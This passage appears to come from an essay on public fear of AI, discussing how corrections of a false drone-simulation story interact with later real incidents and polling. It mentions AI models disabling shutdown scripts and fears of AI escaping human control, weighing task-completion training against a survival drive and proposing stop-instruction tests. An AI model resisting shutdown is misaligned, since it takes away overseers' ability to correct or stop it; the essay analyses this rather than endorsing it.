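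The public has also heard warnings directly from the people building AI. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, presents a Politico poll as a sign that most Americans believe AI leaders who say their technology could destroy humanity. These warnings are predictions, so correcting claims about a past incident would not refute them.

The events of 2026 make it even harder to isolate the effect of older stories. Someone who never saw the correction of the drone story still believes in an event that did not happen, but the fear that AI will escape human control now has much better support than it did in 2023. Similarly, British politicians' vivid example in January was a fictional office, but by the end of July Fortune (2026) could discuss their concerns alongside a real attack.

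Real incidents can also make a false story seem true in retrospect. Someone who half-remembers the drone story may take the Hugging Face attack as proof that the Air Force was lying when it denied the simulation. A survey could detect this by listing the drone story among real incidents and asking people whether each one happened, before asking how worried they are. Repeating the survey after a major incident would show whether belief in the false story had risen.

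For policymakers, the details of a correction may matter more for choosing a remedy than for deciding how much to worry. If models disable shutdown scripts because their training puts finishing a task first, regulators could require developers to test whether a clear instruction to stop overrides the task. If the models had a drive to survive, clearer instructions would be much less reassuring. Either explanation would give legislators reason to worry, but those who have heard only about the survival drive may never think to ask for the test.
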